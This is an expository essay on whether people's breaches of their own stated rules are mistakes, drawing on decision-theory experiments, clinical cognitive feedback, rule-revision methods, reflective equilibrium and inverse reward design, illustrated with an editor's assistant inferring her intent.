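Her two choices break the independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers lottery p to lottery q should still prefer it when she has only a chance λ of playing either one, and otherwise gets some third lottery r:

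if p ≻ q, then λp + (1 − λ)r ≻ λq + (1 − λ)r,

where ≻ means "is preferred to". Here p is the certain $10, q is the 80 per cent chance of $13.50, r is nothing at all, and λ is 0.25.

The argument for the axiom is that the second pair is just the first pair with an added step, in which she spins a wheel that ends the game three times out of four. If the game goes on, she gets the option she picked from the first pair. The certain $10 therefore becomes a 25 per cent chance of $10, and the gamble becomes a 0.25 × 0.80 = 20 per cent chance of $13.50. If the wheel ends the game, she gets nothing whatever she picked, so the wheel seems to give her no reason to change her mind. She could reply that she wanted the $10 because it was certain, and with the wheel it no longer is.

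The statistician Leonard Savage included a closely related axiom, the sure-thing principle, in his theory of rational choice. It holds that if two options lead to the same result in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them. When the economist Maurice Allais showed him a similar problem, Savage broke his own principle. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he wrote that he had thought again, reversed one of his preferences and "corrected an error".

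### Arguments on both sides

Savage had a theory to defend, but Kenneth MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, tried much the same exercise on business executives. He gave them problems designed to make them break several axioms, discussed the results with them and let them change their answers. One axiom was transitivity, which requires someone who picks A over B and B over C to pick A over C. The executives seemed to find it compelling and to want to correct their breaches of it. But because the discussion was free, they could probably guess which answers the interviewer preferred.

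The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, had people make choices and then read an argument for those choices and an argument against them. Few people changed their choices, and many kept violating the axiom. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, point out that the study had only 29 subjects and used no real money, but they also report that Humphrey and Kruse (2024) confirmed the result with a larger sample and real payments.

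Someone who has read the argument for an axiom and still breaks it may disagree with it. A financial adviser who changed such a client's choices to fit the axiom would be carrying out Savage's intent, not the client's. But these researchers discussed the axiom only as it applied to particular problems. They did not ask people beforehand whether they accepted it as a general rule, so their experiments can't show what people do when they break a rule they already hold.

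### Choosing rules for money

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked subjects about the rules before asking them to choose. The 110 subjects were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Each saw a series of rules, drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries paying up to $30. For each rule, they could either let it determine a later choice or make that choice themselves. Under the transitivity rule, for example, someone who picked black over grey and grey over white would automatically get black over white. A dice roll selected one decision from the whole experiment for payment, so accepting a bad rule could cost a subject money.

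Participants then answered 33 lottery questions, chosen because similar ones had led people to break axioms in earlier studies. Whenever someone's choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, a screen showed the choices and the rule together and explained neutrally that following the rule would have meant choosing differently. People could change their choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

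The participants accepted the axioms about 85 per cent of the time. Those who accepted an axiom broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who declined it, a difference that could be chance. Knowing which axioms participants wanted to follow would therefore not have helped predict whether they followed them. The table shows what happened in the 468 conflicts between accepted axioms and choices.

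| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit (%) | Gave up the rule (%) | Left the conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same way each time the same pair comes up | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| Irrelevant alternatives: a lottery picked from three should still win when one of the others is removed | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Branch independence: replacing a part that two lotteries share with another shared part should not change the choice | 22 | 55 | 0 | 41 |
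| Independence | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Dominance: prefer a lottery that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every amount, and a better chance of some | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| All six | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 |

(In the few remaining cases, people changed both sides, or changed their choices and still broke the rule.)

When people resolved a conflict by giving up either the rule or their choices, they gave up the choices almost four times out of five. Nielsen and Rehbeck call those choices mistakes because people withdrew them once they could see what the rule required. The overall figure of 47 per cent depends on the mix of questions, though. Dominance accounted for two-fifths of all the conflicts, and the average would be 57 per cent if each axiom counted equally.

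The results for dominance also show that people may leave a conflict unresolved without rejecting the rule. Dominance was the most popular axiom, and 90 per cent of people accepted it, but people left about half of the conflicts with it unresolved. In one question, the better lottery paid $9.75 with a 90 per cent chance, $1.50 with a 5 per cent chance and $1.25 with a 5 per cent chance. The worse one paid $9.75 with an 85 per cent chance, $9 with a 5 per cent chance and $1.25 with a 10 per cent chance. Someone who compares the lotteries line by line will notice that the second prize is $9 in one and $1.50 in the other, and may pick the worse lottery. There is no obvious good reason to stand by that choice, so many of those who did had probably misunderstood the problem or lost interest.

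The woman who took the certain $10 and then the chance of $13.50 was answering one of the independence questions. In the appendix to *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck report that of 37 people who had accepted the independence axiom and broke it on this pair, 21 left the conflict unresolved, 11 changed their choices to fit the axiom, four gave up the axiom, and one changed a choice but still broke the axiom. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to Savage's view that people who break his axiom have made an error.

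### Rules that nobody should want

People might accept any rule that an experimenter offers, or change their choices just to look consistent. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in six control axioms, each the reverse of a real one. Under control transitivity, someone who prefers A to B and B to C gets C instead of A. People accepted the control axioms only about 11 per cent of the time, and nearly two-thirds accepted none of them. One person accepted all twelve axioms, real and control.

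When choices conflicted with a control axiom, people changed their choices to fit it in 20 per cent of cases and gave up the axiom in 35 per cent. The few people who accept control axioms may be unusual, so a fairer comparison uses those who had accepted both an axiom and its reverse, which was the control. They changed their choices in 40 per cent of conflicts with the real axiom and 19 per cent of conflicts with the control. The content of the rule clearly mattered to them, but people still changed their choices about a fifth of the time to fit a rule that they had no good reason to follow. This suggests that some revisions in favour of the real axioms also came from a wish to be consistent, or from confusion.

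The problem was worse when Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the test online with 500 people, using only independence and its reverse. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 per cent of conflicts with independence and in the same share of conflicts with its reverse.

People who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the independence rule as to give up the rule. Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. Perhaps the less reflective people deferred to the rule, or perhaps they had found the choices harder and welcomed help. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the most troubling to make, and changed them all to follow it. Because this participant was so unsure, the original choices were already weak evidence of intent.

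### Handing a choice to a rule

In these experiments, people accept a rule by delegating a choice to it. In an earlier version of the Bayreuth paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) asked whether people who break axioms would rather have someone make rational decisions for them. Delegating a choice to a rule is stronger evidence of commitment than agreeing with a written statement of it, because people generally dislike having others choose for them.

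Refusing to delegate is harder to interpret. Someone who is sure her choices will be transitive gains little by delegating them to the rule, and she may enjoy choosing. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore ran another version in which anyone who chose for themselves instead of delegating had to pay $1. People accepted the axioms a little more often, but they also accepted the control axioms more often. They resolved 51 per cent of their conflicts with the real axioms, compared with 63 per cent without the charge. Some had probably saved a dollar by accepting a rule that they thought was right only most of the time.

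In a separate task, 46 per cent of participants were willing to give up $1 to have their revised choices under at least one axiom count instead of their original ones.

### Second thoughts about retirement

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) showed people conflicts in their choices without stating any axiom. They asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary retirement investments, and 237 repeated the task two to four weeks later. Each student saw the same options in several forms. One screen might show a gamble whose prize could be a further gamble, and another might show the same final amounts and chances in a single step. If a student chose differently on the two screens, she saw both choices together and had to say whether it made sense for them to be the same or different. She could then change either, both or neither.

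Among the students who took part twice, both kinds of violation fell over the two sessions as a share of those possible: inconsistencies between screens from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent, and intransitive patterns from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that most of the original violations were mistakes.

Reconsideration did not, however, reduce the students' violations of one axiom, which requires people to choose the same way whether or not they can see what might have happened to them earlier. Suppose a 50-year-old investor is choosing between a safe and a risky fund, and the screen also shows, in grey, the fortune she would have had if the market had gone the other way. The axiom requires her to ignore that fortune. The students may have thought that missed fortunes were relevant.

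Benjamin and colleagues also asked students about pairs of choices that were already consistent, to measure how often people revise just because someone invites them to. Students changed those only 1.9 per cent of the time, compared with 46.0 per cent for inconsistent pairs. This rules out aimless switching but not pressure to appear consistent, since a student whose choices already agree feels no such pressure. The control axioms are a better test of that pressure because they create a real conflict with a bad rule.

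### The 2026 reanalysis and replication

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data. The original analysis had treated every conflict as independent, although one person could contribute many, and had given more weight to axioms with more questions. Bayle and colleagues instead calculated the share of violations each person corrected by changing her choices, then compared each axiom with its own control. People corrected their choices reliably more often for the real axiom than for its control in only two cases, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

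People changed their choices in 79 per cent of conflicts with the consistency axiom, but there were only seven conflicts with its control, so the comparison had little chance of detecting a difference. The finding of no difference for independence is more secure because the much larger online sample also showed none.

Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern. People may reject independence, as Slovic and Tversky's subjects seemed to, or they may find it too complicated to recognise a breach even when one is on the screen. The second explanation fits dominance better, since so many people accepted that axiom and then stood by choices that broke it. These data can't show which explanation is right for independence.

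The researchers ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. A typical question in the original study offered a 40 per cent chance of $6 or a 20 per cent chance of $10. Under the axiom, adding a third option, a 20 per cent chance of $7, should not make anyone switch to the $10 gamble, but it makes that gamble look good by comparison. In the new experiment, people who had accepted and broken the axiom corrected an average of 21 per cent of their violations by changing their choices, compared with 7 per cent for the control.

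The difference is statistically clear, and Bayle and colleagues count it as a successful replication. But by the same measure, the Ohio students had corrected 71 per cent, so the new experiment is much weaker evidence that most violations are mistakes. The new participants may have been paying less attention. Fifty-one per cent of them accepted the control axiom, compared with 12 per cent in Ohio, and people who accept both a rule and its reverse have probably not thought much about either.

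### Breaking a rule to avoid regret

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the Ohio experiment had made the axioms look too good. Next to absurd control rules, almost any sensible rule seems attractive, and coloured circles give no hint of why anyone might break it. In their own experiment, in Bonn, they left out the control axioms and called the rules "choice assistants". They also used lotteries that gave people a possible reason to break the axioms, such as this pair:

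| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first offers a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second only 38 per cent, so the dominance axiom favours the first. However, someone who chooses the first may get nothing, in the last column, and know that the second would have paid €30. If she cares enough about avoiding that regret, she could defend choosing the second.

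The 237 people in the main experiment then reviewed all their choices under each axiom together, whether or not they had broken it. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and following it, and intentional if the person ended up declining the axiom and still breaking it. By this standard, about 70 per cent of the clear cases were intentional.

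| Axiom | Accepted at the start (%) | Clear violations that were intentional, everyone (%) | The same, only people who accepted the axiom at the start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 83 | 45 | 13 |
| Transitivity | 68 | 73 | 43–45 |
| Consistency | 54 | 75 | 43–45 |
| Branch independence | 40 | 91 | 63 |

The last two columns differ because the Ohio researchers followed up only people who accepted an axiom, whereas Herweg and colleagues also counted those who declined it. Including them makes sense for judging whether an axiom has any authority over people in general. But someone who declined a choice assistant, made her choices and changed nothing afterwards counts as an intentional violator, even if she only wanted to choose for herself. In about 70 per cent of the intentional cases, people had not changed their minds about the axiom.

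The last column is more relevant to an assistant whose editor has written a guide, because the editor has already accepted the rules. People who had accepted dominance clearly sided with it more often than with their conflicting choices. For transitivity and consistency, people sided with the rule about as often as with their choices. For branch independence, which is close to Savage's sure-thing principle, they sided with their choices more often, though the difference could be chance.

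### The order and wording of the questions

In both the Ohio and Bonn experiments, people answered questions about rules before making choices. People who have just bet money on a rule may be reluctant to drop it half an hour later. Nielsen and Rehbeck see an advantage in this order, because people who later face a conflict are getting advice from themselves, not from an expert in decision-making. A version with the choices first would show how much the order matters. Asking about rules first probably had little effect on the original choices, since accepting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it.

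Wording probably had more influence. In Ohio, 82 per cent accepted branch independence, compared with 40 per cent in Bonn, though the experiments differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to wording alone. Benjamin and colleagues object that a plausible abstract rule is an argument for consistency, and that participants in Ohio were shown no opposing argument. When Slovic and Tversky showed people arguments for both sides of a particular problem, few changed their choices.

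### What giving way reveals

Despite these problems, the experiments show how a person judges the conflict when she sees both the rule and her choices, which neither a list of rules nor a record of choices can show. The choices she sees must be her own, because the choice-blindness experiments found that people will often defend a choice they never made. People's judgments vary so much between axioms that nobody should assume beforehand whether they will give up the rule or change their choices.

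Even when a person decides to follow the rule and change their choices, their aim may remain unclear. The woman who took the certain $10 and then the chance of $13.50 can satisfy the independence axiom by switching to the gamble in the first pair, which makes her look bolder, or to the better chance of $10 in the second, which makes her look more cautious. An adviser who knew only that she accepted the axiom couldn't tell which she wanted. Benjamin and colleagues found that reconsidering made students' choices much less erratic but not systematically more or less cautious, though the estimates were noisy.

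Most of the subjects were students with no special skill at choosing lotteries, and even MacCrimmon's executives were not judging cases from their own work. The rules came from theorists, and a student who gave up branch independence had learned it only that afternoon. An editor deciding whether to give up a word limit she set herself may be more stubborn about it, but she also knows what the limit was for.

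An expert who is shown a conflict between her rule and her choices can also revise the rule. The Ohio students could only keep or drop a rule, and some who left a conflict unresolved may have thought the rule was right in general but wrong for that pair of lotteries.

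## Asking experts to settle gaps between their rules and their decisions

Psychologists have used a method called cognitive feedback, in which they fit a formula to a professional's judgements and show the professional the result, giving them a chance to revise their rules. A doctor might see a bar chart of how much each symptom counted in her last 90 judgements, often beside a colleague's chart.

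### Doctors who saw their own weights

Kirwan and colleagues describe two clinicians who wanted to choose patients for an international arthritis study by the same standard. They had already agreed on the entry criteria, but when each judged 90 written cases, their judgements correlated at only 0.63. They spent an hour discussing their decisions in detail and judged 30 more cases, and the correlation was 0.64. Then they saw charts of the weights fitted to both their judgements, talked for another hour and judged 60 more cases, and the correlation rose to 0.76.

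Kirwan and colleagues conclude that seeing the weights can help where discussion fails. This pair of doctors is weak evidence for that, because with so few cases a change as large as the one from 0.64 to 0.76 would occur by chance about three times in ten. The doctors also saw the charts last, after an hour of discussion and practice on 120 cases.

A trial in an ordinary outpatient clinic found a larger change. For three months, three rheumatologists assessed the severity of their patients' arthritis as usual. For the next three, the clinic displayed the weights fitted to each doctor's assessments, and a computer showed the score each doctor's formula would give the current patient. Kirwan and Currey (1988), in *Analysis of clinical judgment helps to improve agreement*, report that the doctors' pooled agreement, measured by r², rose from 0.62 to 0.92. For one pair who had differed widely,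 the correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.99. The 0.99 figure compares the two doctors' formulas, so it excludes their day-to-day inconsistency. By the end, all three relied mainly on the articular index, a score for tender joints.

The doctors clearly changed how they judged, but the trial can't show that any of them moved closer to what he had always meant to do. Each could see his colleagues' predicted scores while assessing a patient, and may have followed them. In an earlier study, two rheumatologists who shared the care of the same patients believed that they judged in much the same way. Weights fitted to their judgments showed that one relied heavily on the patient's own overall assessment and the other ignored it. A chart of such weights can show two doctors where they differ without settling which of them should change.

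Deciding who should change their mind is easier when there is a correct answer. Researchers used cognitive feedback to teach doctors at a student health service the best way to weigh the signs of a streptococcal throat infection. The doctors' diagnoses improved, and the improvement lasted in their ordinary practice after the experiment. Mehdizadeh (2011), in *Doctors' Clinical Decision Making*, reviewed 64 studies of training in clinical reasoning. A minority of the programmes were meant to make doctors more aware of their own reasoning, and the review found that these were effective. But such programmes can include much more than fitted weights.

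According to Kirwan and colleagues, British general practitioners' reactions to their results ranged from full acceptance to irritated dismissal of the method as "totally artificial and invalid". One centre that had asked to take part wanted to be dissociated from the study after it revealed large differences in how its doctors diagnosed and prescribed. Several doctors elsewhere thought they had changed their policies after seeing their colleagues', but nobody checked whether they had.

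Groups have also used the method to write a common rule. Doherty and colleagues describe meetings, starting in 2005, for the American investigators who had been imposing different fines for identical trucking violations. The investigators set fines for the same cases, saw how differently they had weighted criteria such as culpability, and discussed the reasons. In projects of this kind, the group next writes down a shared policy, judges new cases and sees how the policy would have decided each one. It repeats this until the policy and the judgements agree. The agency put the investigators' final policy on their laptops. That policy didn't have to match what any one investigator had originally intended.

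### Adding exceptions one case at a time

A chart of weights summarises hundreds of decisions, and an expert may not know what to say about it. *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition* (1990), by Paul Compton and Bob Jansen, proposes asking about single cases instead. It draws on their work with a program that interpreted thyroid tests in Sydney. They had noticed that experts justify a conclusion rather than explain how they reached it, and that the justification depends on which other conclusion they are arguing against. Their method, ripple-down rules, therefore always gives the expert something to argue against.

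Suppose the editor's assistant builds such a program. It starts with the rule "reject any story over 3,000 words" and stores the case that prompted it, a 5,000-word travel story in long, winding sentences. The program then rejects a 4,500-word story that the editor would take. It lists the differences between the new story and the stored one, and she picks one that matters, such as the new story's average sentence length of eight words. The program leaves the rule as it is and attaches an exception to accept stories with sentences that short. Because she chose from a list of differences, the exception necessarily covers the new story and excludes the old one.

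If the program later accepts a 9,000-word story she would reject, written in short sentences, she compares it with the 4,500-word one and adds an exception to the exception. Each time, she only has to explain why two existing cases should get different decisions, so she doesn't need to anticipate new ones.

*TellOnce* (2026) describes a similar system for people who write software with AI assistants. The system turns a user's corrections into rules and keeps each exception attached to the rule it modifies, along with the feedback that supports it. It also separates lasting requirements from instructions that apply only to the current job. The editor's assistant needs to make the same distinction. If the editor says "take it, the summer issue is thin", she has explained one acceptance without changing her policy.

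The weakness of ripple-down rules is that they settle every disagreement in favour of the expert's latest decision. If the editor likes a story only because she is in a good mood, the program will still offer her a list of differences, and she will probably find one that sounds reasonable.

People find such exceptions easily. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave 62 members of the public a general statement, a particular fact and some new information that conflicted with them. In one problem, worried people find it hard to concentrate, but someone who is worried concentrates well. All the participants readily explained the conflicts, and 83 per cent of the explanations that the researchers could classify changed or dropped the general statement, often by adding a condition, such as that people with good coping strategies can still concentrate.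 The design encouraged this because participants were meant to accept the new information, whereas an editor can say that her decision was a mistake. But if anyone can produce a plausible exception when asked, the assistant should test the editor's exception before relying on it.

### Criteria that change during grading

An expert's criteria can also change as she applies them. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine people who build products with language models as they checked a model's work. The model had picked out well-known names from 100 tweets and described each in a sentence. The participants chose criteria and graded outputs as good or bad, and a program called EvalGen looked for automatic checks that matched their grades.

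The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they only worked out what those criteria were as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For instance, two participants first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

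They may have realised that "all" was stricter than they had meant, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. Their grades look the same either way. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades. A model fitted to those grades would treat the wish to be consistent as a judgement about quality.

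Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. But participants had at most 40 minutes, and most adopted their task from the researchers, so they probably had few firm intentions about it to begin with. An editor who has handled submissions for two years might change her criteria less. She could still change them, though, since Shankar and colleagues also cite research in which teachers revised their marking schemes as they found new kinds of error.

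Some of the same researchers later built Attune, a program in which a language model compares texts, scores them and proposes criteria and rules that an expert can edit. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with eight experts in medicine, law, education and AI evaluation. An emergency surgeon scoring the severity of injuries saw that the program counted blood loss but not age, and added age because losing blood is more dangerous for a child. Most of the experts also scored a few cases themselves, and several returned to those cases after changing a rule to see whether the program now agreed with them.

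The experts quickly approved most of the proposed criteria. That could mean that the program had put their standards into words, or that it is hard to object to a sensible list. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) studied a team building a chatbot. Experts there made their criteria more descriptive during a review in which they also compared the chatbot's answers with an automated judge's scores. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) proposes that a language model, rather than the expert, revise the criteria whenever they fail to predict the expert's comments. This saves the expert time, but the revised criteria only describe a pattern in her comments until she has read and accepted them.

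A change in someone's criteria does not by itself show whether the new criteria are better. Markiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, studied how 25 people's work changed as they labelled attempts at social influence. There were no agreed correct labels, so the researchers would not count more or less frequent use of any label as an improvement without other evidence.

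### Goodman, Rawls and reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have defended revising rules and decisions in light of each other. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman asked what justifies the rules of logic. He answered that people amend a rule if it leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. This is circular, but Goodman thought this circularity was good because rules and inferences justify each other when people bring them into agreement.

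John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named the end state reflective equilibrium. He began from considered judgements, which exclude those people make when upset, frightened or likely to gain from the answer. He also distinguished making one's existing views consistent from testing them against rival principles and the arguments for those principles. Philosophers now call the second approach wide reflective equilibrium. The editor could make her views consistent by allowing backward stories with clear scenes. To reach a wide equilibrium, she would also have to consider the publisher's best argument for chronological order, including the surveys of learners who gave up.

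On this theory, neither the guide nor the 64 acceptances automatically takes priority. She can correct either in light of the other, and her intent is roughly the policy she would endorse after this reflection.

Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected in 1980 that people can reach equilibrium on a bad rule. A gambler may sincerely believe that tails is due after a run of heads, and bet accordingly. This objection is less damaging to a theory of intent than to a theory of justification, because the gambler does intend to bet that way, though he also intends to win. Kirwan and colleagues mention doctors who gave heart rate the least weight of any sign when judging whether a patient had a clot in the lung, although it was the most important sign in an analysis of confirmed diagnoses. Those doctors could have matched their rule perfectly to their decisions and still wanted to change both after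 seeing that analysis.

A person might also reach more than one equilibrium, depending on where they start. The editor may decide that she was too soft on long stories if she starts with her guide, or that the guide was too strict if she starts with the best of those stories. So anyone who asks her to choose needs to be careful about the order and wording of the questions.

### A protocol for the editor's return

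When the editor returns from leave, the assistant could present the conflicts to her in the following steps. Researchers have used most of these steps, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence with experts.

1. He picks stories on which her guide and her past decisions disagree and mixes in others on which they agree. He checks that each decision on file was really hers, since people readily defend choices they never made.
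2. She reads each story afresh and decides again, without seeing what she did before.
3. He shows her two answers, "take it" and "turn it down", with a short argument for each. He doesn't say which comes from the guide and which from her files, and he varies the order.
4. He reveals the sources and offers four responses: change the rule, change the decision, add an exception or leave the question open. Each requires one sentence of explanation.
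5. Some months later, he slips the same stories into her pile unmarked.
6. He runs the revised guide on old cases, then on new ones that she has decided without looking at it.

Hiding the sources should stop her from siding with the guide merely because she wrote it. This will sometimes fail because an argument about word count, for example, obviously comes from the guide. The assistant can ask her to guess the source of each answer, then give less weight to the answers where she was sure and correct. The four responses should also take equal effort. If she had to write a paragraph to add an exception but only tick a box to change a decision, she might tick the box to save time.

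The repeat in step 5 needs a baseline, because people change some answers for no reason. *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. IV Rheumatologists' assessments of disease remain stable* reports a correlation of 0.70 between the judgements the physicians made of the same cases a year apart. The correlation was 0.83 between the judgements their fitted formulas predicted, so policies may be steadier than single decisions. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, used hidden repeats to check its two labellers. One kept 61 of 80 labels and the other kept 67. The direction of the changes matters too. One labeller changed labels to "annoying" three times and from "annoying" four times, which looks like noise. If the editor changed six answers and all six moved towards the guide, noise would be an unlikely explanation,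 because six random changes would all go the same way only one time in 32.

Running the revised guide on old cases can reveal conflicts that nobody notices by reading it. In a programming example from *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), a new rule about preserving a value's type conflicted with an older rule about invalid input. Two language models read all the rules, and neither named the older one in five attempts. When the researchers reran a stored case, a calculation that should have given 29.75 produced an error instead. They warn that this was a single conflict and don't estimate how often reading misses conflicts.

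The assistant can use new cases to test whether the editor's exception predicts her choices. Suppose she says that long stories are acceptable if the sentences are short. The assistant could find ten pairs of long stories that differ mainly in sentence length and ask which story in each pair she would rather accept. If sentence length made no difference to her, there would be only about a 1% chance that she would choose the story with short sentences in at least nine pairs.

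### Did she mean it before anyone asked?

An exception that passes this test shows what the editor wants now, but not whether she had it in mind for two years or thought of it only when the assistant showed her the conflict. In Moran's terms, the assistant may think he is asking a theoretical question about what she meant, while she answers a deliberative one by making up her mind.

Her old files can help tell these apart. The assistant could show her six of the eleven stories that broke the guide and hold back the other five, along with the long stories she rejected. If her exception also separates the five she accepted from the long ones she rejected, it was probably influencing her before anyone asked. Notes she made at the time would be even better evidence. If the exception doesn't fit, she may have invented it in the session, or she may have had the intention all along and failed to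 apply it, as the Plymouth doctors perhaps did with family history. A poor fit is therefore weaker evidence than a good one.

When the editor chooses the next issue, it hardly matters whether her policy is new. A policy that she adopts with the facts in front of her, and still holds months later, counts as her intent as much as one she has always had. The difference matters when someone wants to know what she meant earlier. A writer whose long story she rejected last year may ask whether that was an oversight, and her new exception doesn't show whether it was. Of the two rheumatologists whose formulas came to agree almost perfectly, at least one had also changed his policy, so a model of how either doctor judged before the trial should not use his later decisions. A company that trains a system on both an expert's old grades and her revised criteria may be mixing two policies, only one of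 which she still holds.

Sometimes the session produces no real intention. An editor who agrees with everything because she has a train to catch has not discovered or adopted a policy, and her answers will probably change when she sees the same stories again.

### When the expert defends both

The editor may say that both her 3,000-word limit and her decision to accept a 4,500-word story are right. People whose lottery choices conflicted with axioms also often left the conflict unresolved, and in some cases they had probably misunderstood the problem. An expert doing her own work may have a better reason for doing so.

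Her rule and her decision may have different purposes. Perhaps she prints a limit of 3,000 words in her guide because writers always overshoot, and if she printed 4,500 she would get 6,000. In that case, she uses the limit to control the length of what writers send and never meant it as a test for accepting stories. The assistant should keep printing the limit and use another standard to choose stories.

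The editor may also be giving the same cue different weights in different settings. The surgeon who tried Attune said that altered consciousness matters more in an alcohol overdose than in an injured patient. If he called it crucial one day and minor the next, he might have been talking about different patients. Similarly, the editor could be strict about length in an issue for beginners and relaxed in one for advanced learners. She would then only have to say which issue each rule is for.

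Or she may want two things that conflict, such as stories that learners will finish and stories that stretch them. The assistant can look for the point where she starts to put one aim ahead of the other by changing one feature at a time, such as by asking about the same story at 3,500, 4,500 and 6,000 words. If she still defends both answers near that point, she has no settled intent about such stories, and he shouldn't invent one by averaging, for example by taking every other long story, which she has never wanted. He can send these stories to her or hold them for a later issue. If he has a page to fill tonight and can't reach her, he can pick one and note on the file that the choice was his, so that nobody later mistakes it for hers.

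## Formal models that infer intent from statements and choices together

If the assistant can't reach the editor, he has to work out what she wants from her guide and her files. Computer scientists face the same problem when they program a robot to serve someone. In inverse reinforcement learning, they try to infer from a person's actions her reward function, a numerical score for how much she wants each possible action or result. Later models also use what she says.

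### Three explanations for the same choices

Most of these methods assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. In their model, the observer sees only a person's behaviour, which depends on her reward function and a "planner", the process that turns her wants into behaviour, including all her skills and biases.

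Suppose the editor always accepts clear stories and rejects muddled ones. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Score for what she does | Score for doing the opposite | How she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is competent and wants clear stories | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher score |
| She always errs and wants muddled stories | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower score |
| She has no aim | 0 | 0 | Accepts clear stories whatever the scores |

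All three predict the same decision on every story, so reading more of her files won't help. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. An assistant who believed that she always errs would fill the next issue with muddled stories and think he was correcting her usual mistake.

We can't identify the right explanation just by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Any explanation that fits must reproduce all the editor's decisions, so its program can't be much shorter than one that just makes those decisions. A programmer could turn that program into any of the three explanations in the table by adding a few lines, so all three are close to the minimum length. Reversing both the scores and the way she picks between them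 also adds very little, so every sensible explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple.

A realistic explanation would probably be longer than any in the table, because it would have to specify each of the editor's biases and its strength. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it, and the results they do prove assume a reasonable programming language. They conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or how they are likely to go wrong. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, for example that an editor isn't wrong about every story.

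Knowing how someone reached a decision can help an observer infer what they wanted. In one poker example, Alice holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, and she calls Bob's bet. She may have worked out the odds and called to win his money. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have called because his confidence convinced her that he would win. An observer who knew her reasoning could tell which, provided they interpreted the steps correctly.

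### What a statement can add

If the assistant asks the editor and she says she wants clear stories, he can rule out that she wants muddled ones only if he trusts her to know what she wants and to say so. The proof applies to any behaviour, including answers to questions. An editor who always acted against her own goals would say she wanted clear stories when she wanted muddled ones. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

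The assistant can infer much of what she wants by assuming only that she is more likely to state her aim than its opposite. He can then take the direction of her aim from her statement and the details from her choices. This assumption is safer for "I want clear stories" than for an exact weight, which the Plymouth doctors often got wrong.

### A rule written with certain cases in mind

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a more specific assumption about how statements err. It assumes that someone who writes down an objective chooses one that works well in the cases she has in mind but may work badly elsewhere.

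In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function for those. The robot then comes to a field of lava. Her reward function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that maximises it may drive straight in.

The researchers treat the written objective as evidence about the true one:

P(written objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × V).

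Here V is how well the robot would do, judged by the true objective, if it followed the written one in the cases the engineer had in mind. A larger β means she is better at writing objectives. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true objective. Objectives that penalise lava and objectives that ignore it lead to the same routes over grass and dirt, so what she wrote is no evidence of whether the robot should avoid lava. The researchers programmed the robot to plan for the worst of the objectives that remained plausible, and in simulations it entered the lava much less often than a robot that took the written objective literally.

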